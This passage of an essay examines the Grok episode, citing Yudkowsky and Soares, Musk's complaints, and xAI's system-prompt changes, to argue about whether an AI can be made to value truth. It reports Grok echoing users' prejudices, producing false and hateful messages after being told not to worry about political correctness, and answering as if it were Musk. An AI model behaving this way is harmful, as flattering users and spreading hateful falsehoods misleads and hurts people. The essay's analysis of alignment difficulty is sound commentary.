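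Yudkowsky and Soares instead emphasize an instruction telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" as long as it could substantiate them. They also note that Musk described Grok as "too eager to please and be manipulated" and complained of deeper problems in the underlying model, which he hoped to fix by training new versions on cleaner data. They don't expect this to work, because they think nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into an AI. They add that Grok sometimes answered as if it were Musk, and that xAI eventually had to tell it not to look up what Musk, the company or Grok itself had said on controversial topics.

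The episode is very weak evidence about whether a mind that loved knowledge would value people. Nobody has shown that Grok loved knowledge, and repeating users' prejudices back to them does little to help a system understand the universe. If xAI's account is right, Grok behaved like a system that aims, or has been instructed, to please its users.

Grok's behaviour is better evidence of how hard it is to make a machine value the truth. Musk told Patel in 2026 that making an AI politically correct could drive it insane, but Grok's worst messages appeared when xAI had told it not to worry about political correctness. The company wanted a machine that cared about the truth, yet a few lines about tone were enough to make it say false and hateful things. A person who valued the truth above everything wouldn't give it up because an employer asked for livelier replies. Still, Grok was a chatbot following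 instructions that its makers could change in a day, and one careless update doesn't prove that nobody could build a machine with more settled values.
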